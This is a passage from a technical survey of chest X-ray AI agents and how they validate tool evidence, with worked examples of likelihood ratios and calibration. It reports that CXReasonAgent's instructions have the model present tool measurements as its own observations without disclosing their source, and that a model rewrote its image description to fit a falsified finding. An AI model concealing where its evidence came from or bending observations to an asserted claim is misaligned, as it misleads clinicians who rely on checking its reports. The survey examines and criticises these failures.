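Showing a model only the relevant region of an image can make its answers less accurate. Chen and colleagues tested this on 589 questions about anatomy and abnormalities, cropping each image to the correct box supplied with SLAKE so that the models didn't have to find the region themselves. GPT-5.5's accuracy on short-answer questions fell from 84.8% to 66.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.3% to 66.8%. GPT-5.1 lost about one point. When the models chose their own boxes, the results were also usually worse than with the full image.

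Chen and colleagues think the crop removes context that the answer needs, such as which side of the body it shows. They acknowledge that they did not separate this from other effects of cropping, such as a tight crop looking unlike the training images. Loss of context is a plausible explanation for chest X-rays in particular. A crop of one costophrenic angle contains neither the heart nor the opposite angle, so a model cannot tell whether the heart has shifted or the other side looks the same. A validator that crops should also take the whole film as input.

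### Measurement as evidence

A measurement avoids some of the trouble with boxes because it turns a region into a number that anyone can compare with a published limit. *CXReasonAgent* takes this approach furthest, since its language model never receives the X-ray. The language model matches each user question to one of 12 tasks and classifies it as a request for a finding or a picture. CheXStruct, a rule-based program, then measures the relevant structures, applies a fixed criterion, and returns the number, the criterion and the conclusion. The language model uses these to write its answer. If the user wants a picture, the program returns the X-ray with the measurement drawn on it.

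Six of the tasks cover the heart, the aorta and the mediastinum (the space between the lungs), two cover the airways, and four cover image quality. None covers pleural effusion, so CXReasonAgent could not check such a claim. One of the quality tasks would still help, because it checks whether both costophrenic angles are fully in the image.

A claim of cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart, can be checked with the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. If the heart measures 15.0 cm across and the chest 28.0 cm, the ratio is 15.0/28.0 = 0.54. This is above the usual limit of 0.5, so the heart counts as enlarged.

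That verdict assumes a PA film, on which the beam passed from back to front. The heart looks larger on AP films (front to back, like most bedside films), so CXReasonAgent raises the limit from 0.50 to 0.55, and the same ratio of 0.54 counts as normal. The projection therefore changes the verdict only for ratios of at least 0.50 but below 0.55. CXReasonAgent works out the projection from the image by measuring how much of each shoulder blade overlaps the lung, so a mistake in outlining the shoulder blades can reverse a verdict about the heart.

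A segmentation error can do the same. In a chest 28.0 cm wide, the PA limit of 0.5 corresponds to a heart width of 14.0 cm, only 1 cm less than the measured 15.0 cm. If the heart mask wrongly included 1.2 cm of fat beside the heart, the true width is 13.8 cm and the true ratio is 0.49, which is normal. The chest width can also be wrong. If the film is AP, 0.54 is normal, but fluid may hide the outer edge of the left lung. If the lung mask then stops 2 cm short, the chest measures 26.0 cm and the ratio becomes 0.58, which counts as enlarged on any film, so an effusion could produce false evidence of an enlarged heart.

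The definition of the ratio also varies. CXReasonAgent divides by the greatest width of the lungs anywhere below the top of the heart, while *X-Ragent* divides by their width at the level where the heart is widest. The second width is never greater than the first, so X-Ragent's ratio is the same or higher for the same masks. A validator should therefore report which definition it used as well as the view, and perhaps how far the ratio is from the limit.

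### How well CXReasonAgent did

The test set for *CXReasonAgent* has 1,946 conversations about 504 X-rays, averaging nearly 11 turns per conversation. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the conversations from CheXStruct's measurements and also marked the answers. The paper calls an answer faithful if it agrees with those measurements, which is not Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of the word. With Gemini 3 Flash as its language model, CXReasonAgent's answers agreed with the measurements 99.7% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's answers agreed 43.1% of the time when it was given the X-ray without the tools, and two other VLMs scored 54% and 58%. CXReasonAgent completed 73.4% of conversations without an error, compared with 8.6% for Gemini alone.

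These figures are much weaker evidence about diagnosis than they appear, because the reference answers come from CheXStruct, the same program that CXReasonAgent calls. If CheXStruct measures a heart wrongly, CXReasonAgent is marked correct for repeating the error, and a VLM that estimates the ratio correctly is marked wrong. In one of the paper's examples, CXReasonAgent gave a ratio of 0.42 and Gemini gave 0.40, and both concluded that the heart was normal.

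Two further comparisons show that much of the advantage comes from access to the measurements. Gemini agreed 93.2% of the time when it received all of CheXStruct's output at once and answered in a single step, so the agent's planning accounts for only the last 6.5 points. The paper also tested fixed templates on 100 conversations, with the correct task already chosen and no language model involved. The templates agreed 100% of the time, even though they sometimes left part of a question unanswered, which suggests that the agreement score mainly measures copying.

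The evidence on the accuracy of the measurements is fairly encouraging. In a manual review, CheXStruct extracted its evidence reliably in 1,198 of 1,200 cases. These cases probably include few of the bedside films on which outlines fail, because they came from an existing benchmark and CheXStruct has its own quality checks. Still, the result suggests that finding large, standard structures on a good film is much easier than drawing a box around an abnormality.

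The language model can also misuse a correct measurement. In one conversation, a small model (Qwen3-8B) identified that its evidence was about the heart while the question was about the mediastinum, but it still answered with limits that the evidence did not support. The paper acknowledges that the agent may pass on incorrect tool output and that nobody has established whether it can detect such errors.

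The agent's instructions make those errors harder for a user to catch. Under them, the language model must write as if it had looked at the X-ray and made the measurements itself, and it must not mention that the information came from elsewhere. A user who reads "I count 9 right posterior ribs" has no way to know that a separate program did the counting. Since the system is meant to make evidence checkable, it would be better to instruct the model to disclose where its information came from.

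### Combining regions, crops and measurements

The language model in *X-Ragent* is an 8-billion-parameter VLM that takes the X-ray itself as input. In the first of two turns, it processes the whole film and determines whether it needs more evidence. It can call a segmenter (CXAS or BiomedParse), crop to the resulting box, or query another language model about how a disease typically looks on an X-ray. In the second turn, it answers using the original film, the crop and any text.

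A separate program, which the language model does not control, supplies the measurements. It first checks that the image is a PA film and that the masks are usable, then provides the cardiothoracic ratio, a comparison of the two lungs' areas, and the shift of the structures between the lungs. On ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 six-option questions from Fallahpour and colleagues, the program withheld the measurements for 31% of inputs. One of the withheld cardiothoracic ratios was 1.79, which would mean a heart nearly twice as wide as the chest. X-Ragent treats withheld measurements as unavailable rather than normal.

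The researchers first trained the model on 7,715 worked examples and then by trial and reward. The reward for an attempt was:

reward = format + accuracy × (1 + 0.5 × consistency − 0.05 × tool calls)

Format is −1 for a malformed answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Consistency ranges from 0 to 1, depending on how correctly the model interpreted the relevant measurements. Because accuracy multiplies the bracket, the model gets no credit for interpreting measurements correctly if its answer is wrong. This is a drawback when the model reads the evidence correctly but the evidence points to the wrong diagnosis. The score on ChestAgentBench was 71.7% with the formula above, compared with 69.8% when the researchers added the two extra terms regardless of whether the answer was right.

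The 71.7% compares with 63.1% for MedRAX and 55.1% for the same VLM before training. Most of the improvement over the untrained VLM came from training rather than the tools. The trained model scored 67.4% with every source of extra evidence switched off, so training accounts for 12.3 of the 16.6 points and the evidence for 4.3. Removing the segmenter and crop lowered the score by 1.6 points, and removing the measurements lowered it by 0.9. Removing the disease descriptions lowered it the most, by 2.2 points, and those are general knowledge that contains nothing about the patient's image.

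The check on the film and masks made little difference to accuracy. With it, 17 answers changed from wrong to correct and 11 from correct to wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce. The check is still worth having, because a ratio of 1.79 would mislead anyone who took it for evidence, even if the final multiple-choice answer stayed the same.

### What the region datasets mark

Developers need images with marked regions to train and score these tools. Most of these images come from four public collections of chest X-rays: VinDr-CXR, PadChest-GR, Chest ImaGenome and CheXlocalize. MedGround-Bench, which tests whether models use the regions they cite, reuses these datasets.

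| Dataset | Who made the marks | What the marks show |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 17 radiologists in Vietnam, with three readers for each training image | Boxes around 22 types of local abnormality |
| PadChest-GR | Radiologists, with up to two sets of boxes per sentence | Boxes for each sentence that describes a finding as present |
| Chest ImaGenome | A program, with clinicians checking a small subset | Boxes around 29 anatomical regions, linked to statements in the report |
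| CheXlocalize | Radiologists | Outlines of 10 types of finding |

*CURE* (2026) notes that Chest ImaGenome is a subset of MIMIC-CXR limited to frontal films. Its boxes outline anatomical regions, so they are larger than boxes around a finding. Kang and colleagues report that models trained on such anatomical boxes did poorly on PadChest-GR. They also point out that radiologists disagree about where a box should end, so even a perfect reader would not reach an IoU of 1 against another reader's boxes.

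The larger problem for checking claims is that the radiologists who annotated VinDr-CXR, PadChest-GR and CheXlocalize marked only findings that are present. PadChest-GR includes sentences about absent findings but gives them no boxes. None of the three datasets has a mark for a sharp costophrenic angle, for example. Developers can use these datasets to test whether a validator finds supporting evidence, but they have almost nothing to test whether it finds refuting evidence.

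Kang and colleagues used only phrases that had at least one box, which is reasonable for a test of localisation. But such a test doesn't penalise a model that draws a box for every phrase, even when the finding isn't there.

Chest ImaGenome is a partial exception because it has boxes for both costophrenic angles on healthy and abnormal films, and it can link a region to a statement that a finding is absent. But a program drew most of the boxes and took the statements from the reports, so neither shows that a radiologist looked at the angle and judged it sharp. For a proper test of refuting evidence, radiologists would need to mark the places that led them to reject a diagnosis and record whether the film could have shown the sign.

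## Having a model weigh the evidence when tools disagree

Suppose a report generator outputs "left pleural effusion" for an upright chest X-ray, but a classifier gives effusion a 20% probability. The film shows a blunted left costophrenic angle without the curved upper edge that fluid usually forms. An agent that uses both tools has to decide which one to believe. In CXRAgent, a language model writes down the evidence for and against each tool's claim, then rates the claim. Other systems learn from experience which tool to trust, look up similar patients, or withhold doubtful outputs from the model that answers.

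### How CXRAgent's validator works

CXRAgent's central model, which Lou and colleagues call the director, is either GPT-4o or Qwen-VL-Max, a general-purpose VLM from Alibaba. It chooses among six medical VLMs as tools, including MedGemma and the report generators LLaVA-Rad and MAIRA-2. The set has no program that outlines or measures anatomy. After a tool returns an answer, the Evidence-driven Validator fills in four fields for each claim. The last column of the table shows them filled in for the effusion example.

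| Field | Contents | Effusion example |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A short restatement of the tool's claim | There is a left pleural effusion |
| Supportive evidence | Image findings that confirm the claim | The left costophrenic angle is blunted |
| Refuting evidence | Contradictory findings, or the absence of key ones | There is no curved upper edge |
| Confidence assessment | A judgement based on both kinds of evidence | Medium |

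Lou and colleagues require visual evidence to be unambiguously linked to the abnormality and visible in the image, rather than inferred from earlier context. They also require that nothing in the image clearly contradicts the claim and that the evidence is sufficient to justify using the claim in the diagnosis. These last two requirements are conditions for accepting a claim rather than for counting a sign as evidence, since one sign can be good evidence even when another points the other way.

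The validator rates each claim High, Medium or Low, though the paper doesn't define the boundary between Medium and High. The director does not use a Low-rated claim directly in its diagnosis, whether the claim is contradicted or merely unsupported. Instead, it tries another tool that does a similar job but has a different architecture, and compares the results. Significant refuting evidence can also prompt the director to do this. If the matter is still unclear, the director writes a cautious interpretation that points out the discrepancy to the radiologist.

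The director then either answers directly or consults a team of virtual specialists, which are prompted roles such as "cardiologist". The specialists can work in sequence, take separate parts of the case, or answer specific questions.

Lou and colleagues argue that earlier agents treated all tools as equally reliable and had no way to settle conflicts between them. Their validator needs no training, puts every tool's output in the same format, and gives reasons for each rating. It also works with any tool, so a developer can add a newer one without changing the rest. Perhaps its best feature is that it judges each output individually, so it can reject a mistake by a tool that is usually right. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the validator adds delay and requires enough hardware to run a large model alongside several tools.

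### A claim of hyperinflation and a claim of effusion

In one of the paper's examples, MedGemma reported "right upper lobe hyperinflation" (too much air in the upper right lung) and a hazy area lower down. LLaVA-Rad reported no focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax. The validator checked for signs of hyperinflation, found neither increased lucency (an unusually dark lung) nor a flattened diaphragm, and rated the claim "not well-supported". It gave LLaVA-Rad's negative findings high confidence because the lungs were clear and the costophrenic angles were sharp. The director then consulted a virtual cardiologist and a virtual pulmonologist, and dropped the unsupported findings from its report.

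Rejecting the hyperinflation claim was reasonable, but the two missing signs do not deserve equal weight. A flattened diaphragm mainly indicates overinflation of the whole lung, so its absence is weak evidence about one upper lobe. The absence of increased lucency in that lobe matters more. The evidence for LLaVA-Rad's negative findings is also incomplete, because clear lungs count against consolidation and sharp angles count against effusion, but neither rules out a pneumothorax. To rule that out, the validator would need to establish that the lung's vessels reach the chest wall. It missed this because it rated three negative claims together.

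In the paper's failure case, the radiologist reported an enlarged heart, pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and an opacity at the left base that might be effusion and atelectasis. LLaVA-Rad's output included a claim of small effusions on both sides. The validator's output listed blunted costophrenic angles as evidence for the claim, but described the blunting as "not very pronounced" and the claim as "plausible but less definitive". The virtual cardiologist's output then presented the two effusions as fact. The final report described subtle blunting on both sides that could indicate small effusions, and omitted the opacity at the left base.

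Lou and colleagues attribute the error to diseases that look alike, since an opacity can be either atelectasis or effusion. The format of the check probably contributed too. "Small bilateral pleural effusions" is two claims, one for each side, and a validator that checked them separately would have had to decide whether there was an effusion on the right. The validator also checks only what the tools claim, and neither tool singled out the left base, so nothing prompted it to look there.

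The agent could have found a disagreement here. The paper also prints MedGemma's full report on the same film, which says that no pleural effusion is visible. Inside CXRAgent, however, MedGemma's output was about possible pneumonia. Nothing prompted the director to query MedGemma about effusion, because the validator had found LLaVA-Rad's claim plausible.

### How much the validator improves accuracy

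Lou and colleagues tested CXRAgent on CheXbench, a benchmark of chest X-ray questions, and added its parts one at a time. The table gives the average accuracy over 11 tasks.

| Configuration | Qwen-VL-Max | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Director alone | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| With tools | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| With tools and validator | 65.4% | 64.3% |
| Full system, with virtual specialists | 67.0% | 66.3% |

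The validator raised accuracy by 2.4 points with Qwen-VL-Max and 3.8 with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose in 21 of the 22 combinations of task and director. On a second benchmark, Medical-CXR-VQA, the validator added 1.4 points with each director, or about 14 more correct answers out of 1,000. It also raised the scores for written reports, mostly by small amounts.

Without the validator, the tools lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on five of the 11 tasks. In identifying which view the film showed, for example, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.7%. The validator raised it only to 73.3%, and the full system reached 74.0%, so GPT-4o did better on this task without any of CXRAgent's additions. With Qwen-VL-Max, however, the tools lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 83.6%, and the validator brought it back to 86.6%.

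The ablation shows that adding the validator helps, but not why. The validator makes the director look at the image again, puts the tool outputs in a standard format, and keeps some of them out of the diagnosis. Any of these could improve accuracy even if the listed evidence were poor. A useful control would have the director re-examine the image after each tool call without listing any evidence.

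Lou and colleagues also tested the director with deliberately misleading outputs. They took multiple-choice questions that ask for a single disease and presented all four options to the director as if each came from a different tool, so one output was correct and three were wrong. The first results column below shows the director's accuracy on the same task with no tools, taken from the main ablation.

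| Images and director | No tools | Four outputs, no validator | Four outputs, with validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, GPT-4o | 29.7% | 25.6% | 27.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR, Qwen-VL-Max | 31.7% | 26.1% | 31.8% |
| CheXpert, GPT-4o | 49.7% | 42.0% | 46.2% |
| CheXpert, Qwen-VL-Max | 51.4% | 43.7% | 45.6% |

The validator improved accuracy by 1.9 to 5.7 points, which Lou and colleagues present as evidence that it suppresses unreliable conclusions. But chance is 25%, so the agent was still close to guessing on MIMIC-CXR. The four outputs add no information because they only repeat the options in the question, so a director that ignored them should be as accurate as it is without tools. With the validator, the director matched its accuracy without tools in one of the four rows and fell 2.0 to 5.8 points short in the others. The test therefore shows that the validator limits the harm from bad outputs,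 but not that it can find the correct claim among several wrong ones better than the director could alone.

### Whether the evidence itself is right

All of these experiments score the final answer or report. Lou and colleagues do not measure how often the signs the validator cites are really in the image. They also do not report what share of High, Medium and Low claims were true, so readers can't tell whether the levels are calibrated, or even in the right order. Both would be fairly easy to measure. Radiologists could mark each cited sign as present, absent or impossible to judge, and the researchers could count the true claims at each level.

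The printed examples also suggest that the validator did not always keep to its three levels. "Not well-supported" presumably means Low, but "less certain but still plausible" could be Medium or Low. The difference matters because a Low rating makes the agent call another tool.

The evidence is given in words, without coordinates. That is acceptable for a costophrenic angle, which a radiologist can find without help, but some of the evidence is much vaguer. In the failure case, the validator restated MedGemma's claim as increased opacity in the lower lung fields that could indicate pneumonia, and the supporting evidence was the same increased opacity. This adds no reason to believe the claim, and a reader cannot tell which part of which lung to inspect.

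The validator is also a reasoning procedure that the director carries out, with no additional vision model, according to Lou and colleagues. If GPT-4o cannot detect a faint blunting, neither can the validator. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Verification Mirage*, using six smaller VLMs that checked answers to medical image questions. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced the answer itself. When models that had answered wrongly tried again without seeing their first answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it.

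CXRAgent avoids part of this problem because its validator checks claims from other models. However, the results from Jin and colleagues suggest that a second look by the same model is not an independent check. A model can also change its written description to fit a claim. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a model first described the diaphragms as normally curved. After it received a false claim attributed to a radiologist, it reported that the curve was lost.

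Five radiologists evaluated CXRAgent by comparing pairs of reports on 100 X-rays. They could consult the image and a reference report, but did not know which system had written which report. On average, they preferred CXRAgent's report for accuracy in 67.2% of comparisons and for clinical usefulness in 69.6%. Lou and colleagues attribute the preference for usefulness mainly to the visual evidence behind the reports. This is possible, but the study did not ask the radiologists to rate that evidence.

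The average also combines very different results against different opponents. On accuracy, CXRAgent won 84.2% of its comparisons with MedRAX but only 50.8% of those with LLaVA-Rad, with 6.4% tied. On completeness, LLaVA-Rad won slightly more often than CXRAgent, 45.8% to 42.6%, with 11.6% tied. LLaVA-Rad is one of CXRAgent's own tools, so on this evidence, CXRAgent with its validator and specialists wrote reports only a little better than that tool did alone.

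### Learning which tool to trust

TEA-CXA is the agent that Huai and colleagues trained to choose between MedGemma and Lingshu, and it runs on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. For each training question it makes several attempts, and when the tools disagree, its instructions tell it to trust one at random. This stops it from always favouring the tool that writes the longer explanation. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and correctly formatted tool calls and answers earn 0.1 each. The training method then compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

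advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at a question about effusion. It trusts MedGemma in two of them, answers correctly and earns 1.2 each time. It trusts Lingshu in the other two, answers wrongly and earns 0.2 each time. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. Training makes choices with a positive advantage more likely. Over many questions, the agent can learn that one tool is better at questions about effusion.

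Huai and colleagues tested TEA-CXA on 618 CheXbench questions, only on questions it had not seen in training. It answered 73.8% correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu alone and 66.7% for MedGemma alone. An untrained agent that read both tools' answers scored 69.3%, slightly worse than using Lingshu alone.

TEA-CXA resolved conflicts better than the alternatives, though its 63.8% success rate looks modest. The published percentages imply 174 questions on which the tools disagreed and one was right, and TEA-CXA chose correctly on 111 of them. An agent that always chose Lingshu would have been right on 98, or 56%, almost as good as the 57.5% for MedRAX's method. MedRAX's reasoning about the two answers therefore added almost nothing to a fixed preference for the better tool.

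TEA-CXA's advantage was uneven. About two-thirds of the conflicts came from OpenI, a part of the benchmark where the two tools were almost equally accurate. There, TEA-CXA chose correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with 55.5% for MedRAX's method. On the other two parts, it reached 69.2% and 89.7%. This is what one would expect of an agent that learns which tool is better for each type of question, because that knowledge helps little when the tools are about equally good and the agent has to decide which one is right about a particular film.

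Training TEA-CXA takes much longer with each added tool, which is why Huai and colleagues used only two. A hospital that updated a tool or bought a new X-ray machine might have to train the agent again. The agent also does not have to list visual evidence, so a radiologist who disagrees with its choice has nothing specific to inspect.

*Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) applies similar training to an agent with six chest X-ray tools, each of which returns a score for the condition in question. The agent has instructions to consult several tools, treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, and answer with a probability. In the effusion example, such an agent could answer 0.5 instead of choosing between the report generator and the classifier.

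### Comparing with similar patients

*RadAgents* divides a chest X-ray among five agents, each responsible for an area such as the airway or the diaphragm. A sixth agent assigns the work, and a seventh, the Synthesizer, combines the results and looks for contradictions. When it finds one, it retrieves the three most similar X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with their reports, and uses them to decide between the tools.

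The agents follow a fixed procedure for an effusion. One tool outlines the lungs and the costophrenic angles, and another outlines the fluid. A program then divides the height of the fluid by the height of the lung. An effusion under a quarter of the lung's height counts as small, and one over half counts as large. The agents also check for a blunted angle. If the tools disagree about the left side, a radiologist can check the outlines to see whether the marked area is fluid, which CXRAgent's written evidence does not allow.

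Retrieval raised accuracy from 71.5% to 74.6% on the parts of CheXbench that Huai and colleagues used, and from 66.9% to 73.6% on ChestAgentBench. But retrieval can also mislead. In a separate test on 100 cases, the helpful rate was 62% and the harmful rate was 14% with three retrieved X-rays. Using five raised the helpful rate only to 65% but the harmful rate to 20%. The whole system averaged 41 seconds per ChestAgentBench question, compared with 25 for a single agent with tools.

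In one example from the paper, the Synthesizer had to decide whether the trachea, or windpipe, was in the midline. A segmenter outlined the trachea and a simple rule classified it as midline, but a VLM described it as deviated to the right. Of the three similar X-rays, two showed deviation to the right and one showed a midline trachea. The Synthesizer concluded with high confidence that the trachea was deviated, and suggested that the rule was wrong because the patient was rotated.

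The answer was correct according to the paper, but this reasoning does not justify high confidence. Similar films from other patients can at most show how often an appearance goes with a finding, which is a reason to look again but not evidence of where this patient's trachea lies. The remark about rotation could support either answer, because turning a patient can make a central trachea look deviated. RadAgents' own list of procedures includes a better test, which is to compare the trachea with the spine at several levels. That would have addressed the disagreement with evidence from the patient's own film.

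### Treating a segmentation as evidence that may be wrong

*Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after a segmenter returns a mask. In its system, TUNE, one model plays several roles. A Planner chooses what to segment, ideally something that distinguishes between the possible answers. A Presenter then chooses how to draw the mask on the image, for example as an outline, a crop or a pair of measuring marks. The model answers the question once from the original image and once with the mask. If the answers differ, a Critic chooses between them.

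The instructions for the second answer include the sentence "Treat it as evidence, not as an answer." They warn that the tool may have segmented the wrong structure, and tell the model to check the highlighted region and ignore it if it is wrong.

An agent that finds the right region of an image may still get a worse answer by highlighting it. Huang and colleagues gave a trained model the true outline of the lungs on a set of chest X-rays labelled as COVID-19, another infection or normal. The outline corrected the model's answer on 8.1% of questions but made a correct answer wrong on 5.7%. How the region was shown also mattered. With GPT-5.6, replacing a coloured overlay with measuring marks raised accuracy on these X-rays by 14.7 percentage points but lowered it by 6.0 points on images of bowel polyps.

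Huang and colleagues then replaced the segmenter's masks with random wrong ones on 2,494 questions about ultrasound, X-ray, endoscopy and CT images.

| Mask | No tool | Mask as overlay | With Presenter, no Critic | Full TUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the segmenter | 68.2% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Random wrong mask | 68.2% | 64.2% | 63.5% | 68.6% |

Without the Critic, wrong masks lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points, so the warning in the instructions was not enough. With the Critic, accuracy was about the same as with no tool. An agent that keeps an answer formed without the tool can fall back on it. CXRAgent's director has no such answer, because it does not record its own reading before the tools respond.

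*ToolGate* (2026) gives more direct evidence about warnings, although it used everyday photographs. When a model received a false message that a detector had found no trace of an object plainly in the picture, its average probability that the object was visible fell from nearly 1 to 0.142. An instruction to distrust tool outputs that contradicted the image raised that probability only to 0.461.

Huang and colleagues had to train the Critic, because prompting a model to choose between the two answers lowered accuracy on all four sets of images, by between 0.5 and 3.2 points. They then trained it on pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. With the final model, adding the trained Critic raised average accuracy on another selection of four datasets from 83.6% to 85.9%, but accuracy on the chest X-rays rose only from 71.8% to 72.3%.

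This seems to conflict with CXRAgent's results, since its validator is prompted and still helped. Model size may explain some of the difference, because Huang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model and Lou and colleagues used much larger ones. The tasks also differ. CXRAgent's validator rates other models' claims, while the Critic chooses between two answers from the same model, one of which may have been influenced by a misleading mask.

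The Critic did better when it could see more of the evidence. On 27 pairs of answers about polyps, it chose correctly 15 times from the text alone, 17 times with the original image, and 20 times with the mask as well. The sample is too small to establish the size of the effect, but the trend favours showing a validator the marked region instead of a description of it.

### Keeping doubtful outputs from the model that answers

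Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* that it is too late to judge a tool's output in the same context as the answer, because a language model cannot choose to ignore what it has read. They call the resulting errors "evidence hijacking" and say that annotating outputs with supporting and refuting evidence, as CXRAgent does, is among the methods still prone to them.

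They measure the effect of an output by how much it changes the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

value of the output = log(probability with the output) − log(probability without it)

Suppose the patient in the effusion example does have an effusion. From the film alone, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.70. After it reads the classifier's 20%, it gives 0.35. The value of the classifier's output is log(0.35) − log(0.70) = −0.69, which is negative because the output lowered the probability of the correct answer. If the output had raised the probability to 0.90, its value would have been about +0.25.

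In Zhang and colleagues' system, a separate Checker decides whether to accept each tool's output. Every tool result goes on a card with its supporting material, such as an outline drawn on the image. The Checker receives the image and the cards, but not the answering model's reasoning or preferred answer. It uses conflicts between cards to decide where to look, but accepts or rejects each card based on whether the image supports it, since several tools can agree on a wrong result. The answering model then receives only the accepted cards.

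A filter like this can help because the model reads less or because it reads better evidence. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing the Checker with a random filter that accepts the same number of cards for each case. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with all the cards, 63% with a random half and 66% with the half that the Checker chose. Three points of the improvement come from reading less, and only the other three come from the Checker's ability to tell good evidence from bad. Lou and colleagues did not make this comparison, so some of the improvement from CXRAgent's validator may come simply from discarding outputs.

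Zhang and colleagues tested their system on medical questions in text, eye images for glaucoma, and 431 chest X-rays of children for pneumonia. They report that the Checker significantly outperformed the random filter on all three tasks, which is better evidence of real selection than CXRAgent's ablation. However, the Checker is only partly separate from the answering model, because both are copies of Qwen3-VL-8B. The answering model's tentative answer cannot influence the Checker, but both copies have the same weaknesses in reading an image. The Checker also has less information to use on chest X-rays, where most cards hold findings or a written report, than on eye images, where it can compare an outline with the structure itself.

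Another option is to keep a running probability for each suspected finding, as the system in *Visual Harness Scales General VLMs to Medical Images* (2026) does. Each finding has an identifier, a location in the image and measurements. When a VLM inspects the location, the system updates the probability based on the VLM's verdict, its confidence and how thorough the inspection was. A quick look at the whole film would therefore change the probability of a left effusion less than a close inspection of the left costophrenic angle. The system also checks that every number in the final answer links to a measuring tool's output.

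## Scoring confidence and deciding when to defer

A validator records which signs it found and which it looked for but did not find, and must then turn these results into a confidence score. The designer has to decide what the agent does at each confidence level. The systems described below combine evidence using simpler rules than the standard method from probability theory, and comparing them with that method shows what those rules leave out.

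### Likelihood ratios and the weight of evidence

The method uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

The numbers here for the "left pleural effusion" case are invented. Suppose 20% of patients who have this kind of X-ray have a left effusion, so the odds start at 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The tool reports an effusion in 80% of patients who have one (sensitivity 0.8) and in 10% of those who don't (specificity 0.9). When it reports one, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds rise to 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is a probability of 2/3, or about 0.67.

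The validator then looks for the curved upper edge of an effusion and doesn't find it. Suppose this edge is missing on 27% of upright films with an effusion and on 90% of those without. The ratio is 0.27/0.90 = 0.3, the odds fall to 0.6, and the probability is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. The claim is now more likely false than true, even though a fairly accurate tool made it.

The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions, so a reader can see how much each sign contributed and remove any they disagree with. The table gives the weights in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio.

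| Step | Likelihood ratio | Weight (decibans) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | none | none | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The tool reports an effusion | 8 | +9.0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| The curved upper edge is missing | 0.3 | −5.2 | 0.6 | 0.375 |

By the same arithmetic, a missing sign means little on a supine film. If the edge is missing in 90% of supine patients with an effusion and 95% of those without, the likelihood ratio is 0.95, and the probability of an effusion falls only from 0.67 to 0.65.

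The confidence also depends on the starting probability. In a clinic where only 2% of patients have a left effusion, the same report from the same tool gives a probability of 0.14, so a developer can't assign one confidence to "the tool reported effusion" and use it everywhere.

Researchers with enough reliably diagnosed films can estimate likelihood ratios by counting. They could calculate a ratio for each of CXRAgent's High, Medium and Low ratings in the same way.

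### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent both among patients who have the condition and among those who don't. Suppose the validator consults a second model that has the same sensitivity and specificity as the tool and that also reports an effusion. Multiplying by 8 again raises the odds from 2 to 16, and the probability to 0.94.

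But the two models may share an image encoder, the component that converts pixels into numbers the rest of the model uses. In that case, if one model mistakes an old scar for fluid, the other probably will too. Suppose the second model agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first correctly reports an effusion, and 60% of the time when the first reports one that isn't there. The second report then has a ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 instead of 8, and the probability rises only to 0.76. If the second model always agreed, its ratio would be 1 and its report wouldn't change the probability.

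Shared training data can have the same effect. To correct for this, developers can measure one ratio for the two models together by counting how often both report an effusion in patients with and without one. This takes more labelled films than testing each model alone, and developers have to repeat it whenever either model changes.

The missing edge is probably not independent of the tool's report either. The 27% in the example describes all patients with an effusion, but the validator checks only those whose effusion the tool reported. Those effusions may be larger and show the edge more often. If so, a missing edge is stronger evidence against the claim than a ratio of 0.3 implies.

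### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches frequency, so that 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary. It groups claims into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all claims in the bin) × |share true − average confidence|

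Suppose a validator scores 100 claims. It scores 60 of them at 0.9, and 45 of those (75%) are true. It scores the other 40 at 0.3, and 10 of those (25%) are true. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A validator can have a perfect ECE without helping anyone tell true claims from false ones. In the example, 55 of the 100 claims are true, so a validator that scored every claim 0.55 would have an ECE of 0. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the constant score and 0.74 for the validator in the example.

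The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. The example validator scores 0.202, and the constant forecast of 0.55 scores 0.248. A constant forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25, because every squared error is 0.5². This is a useful minimum standard, since anyone can reach it without looking at an image.

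### Confidence that a model states in words or digits

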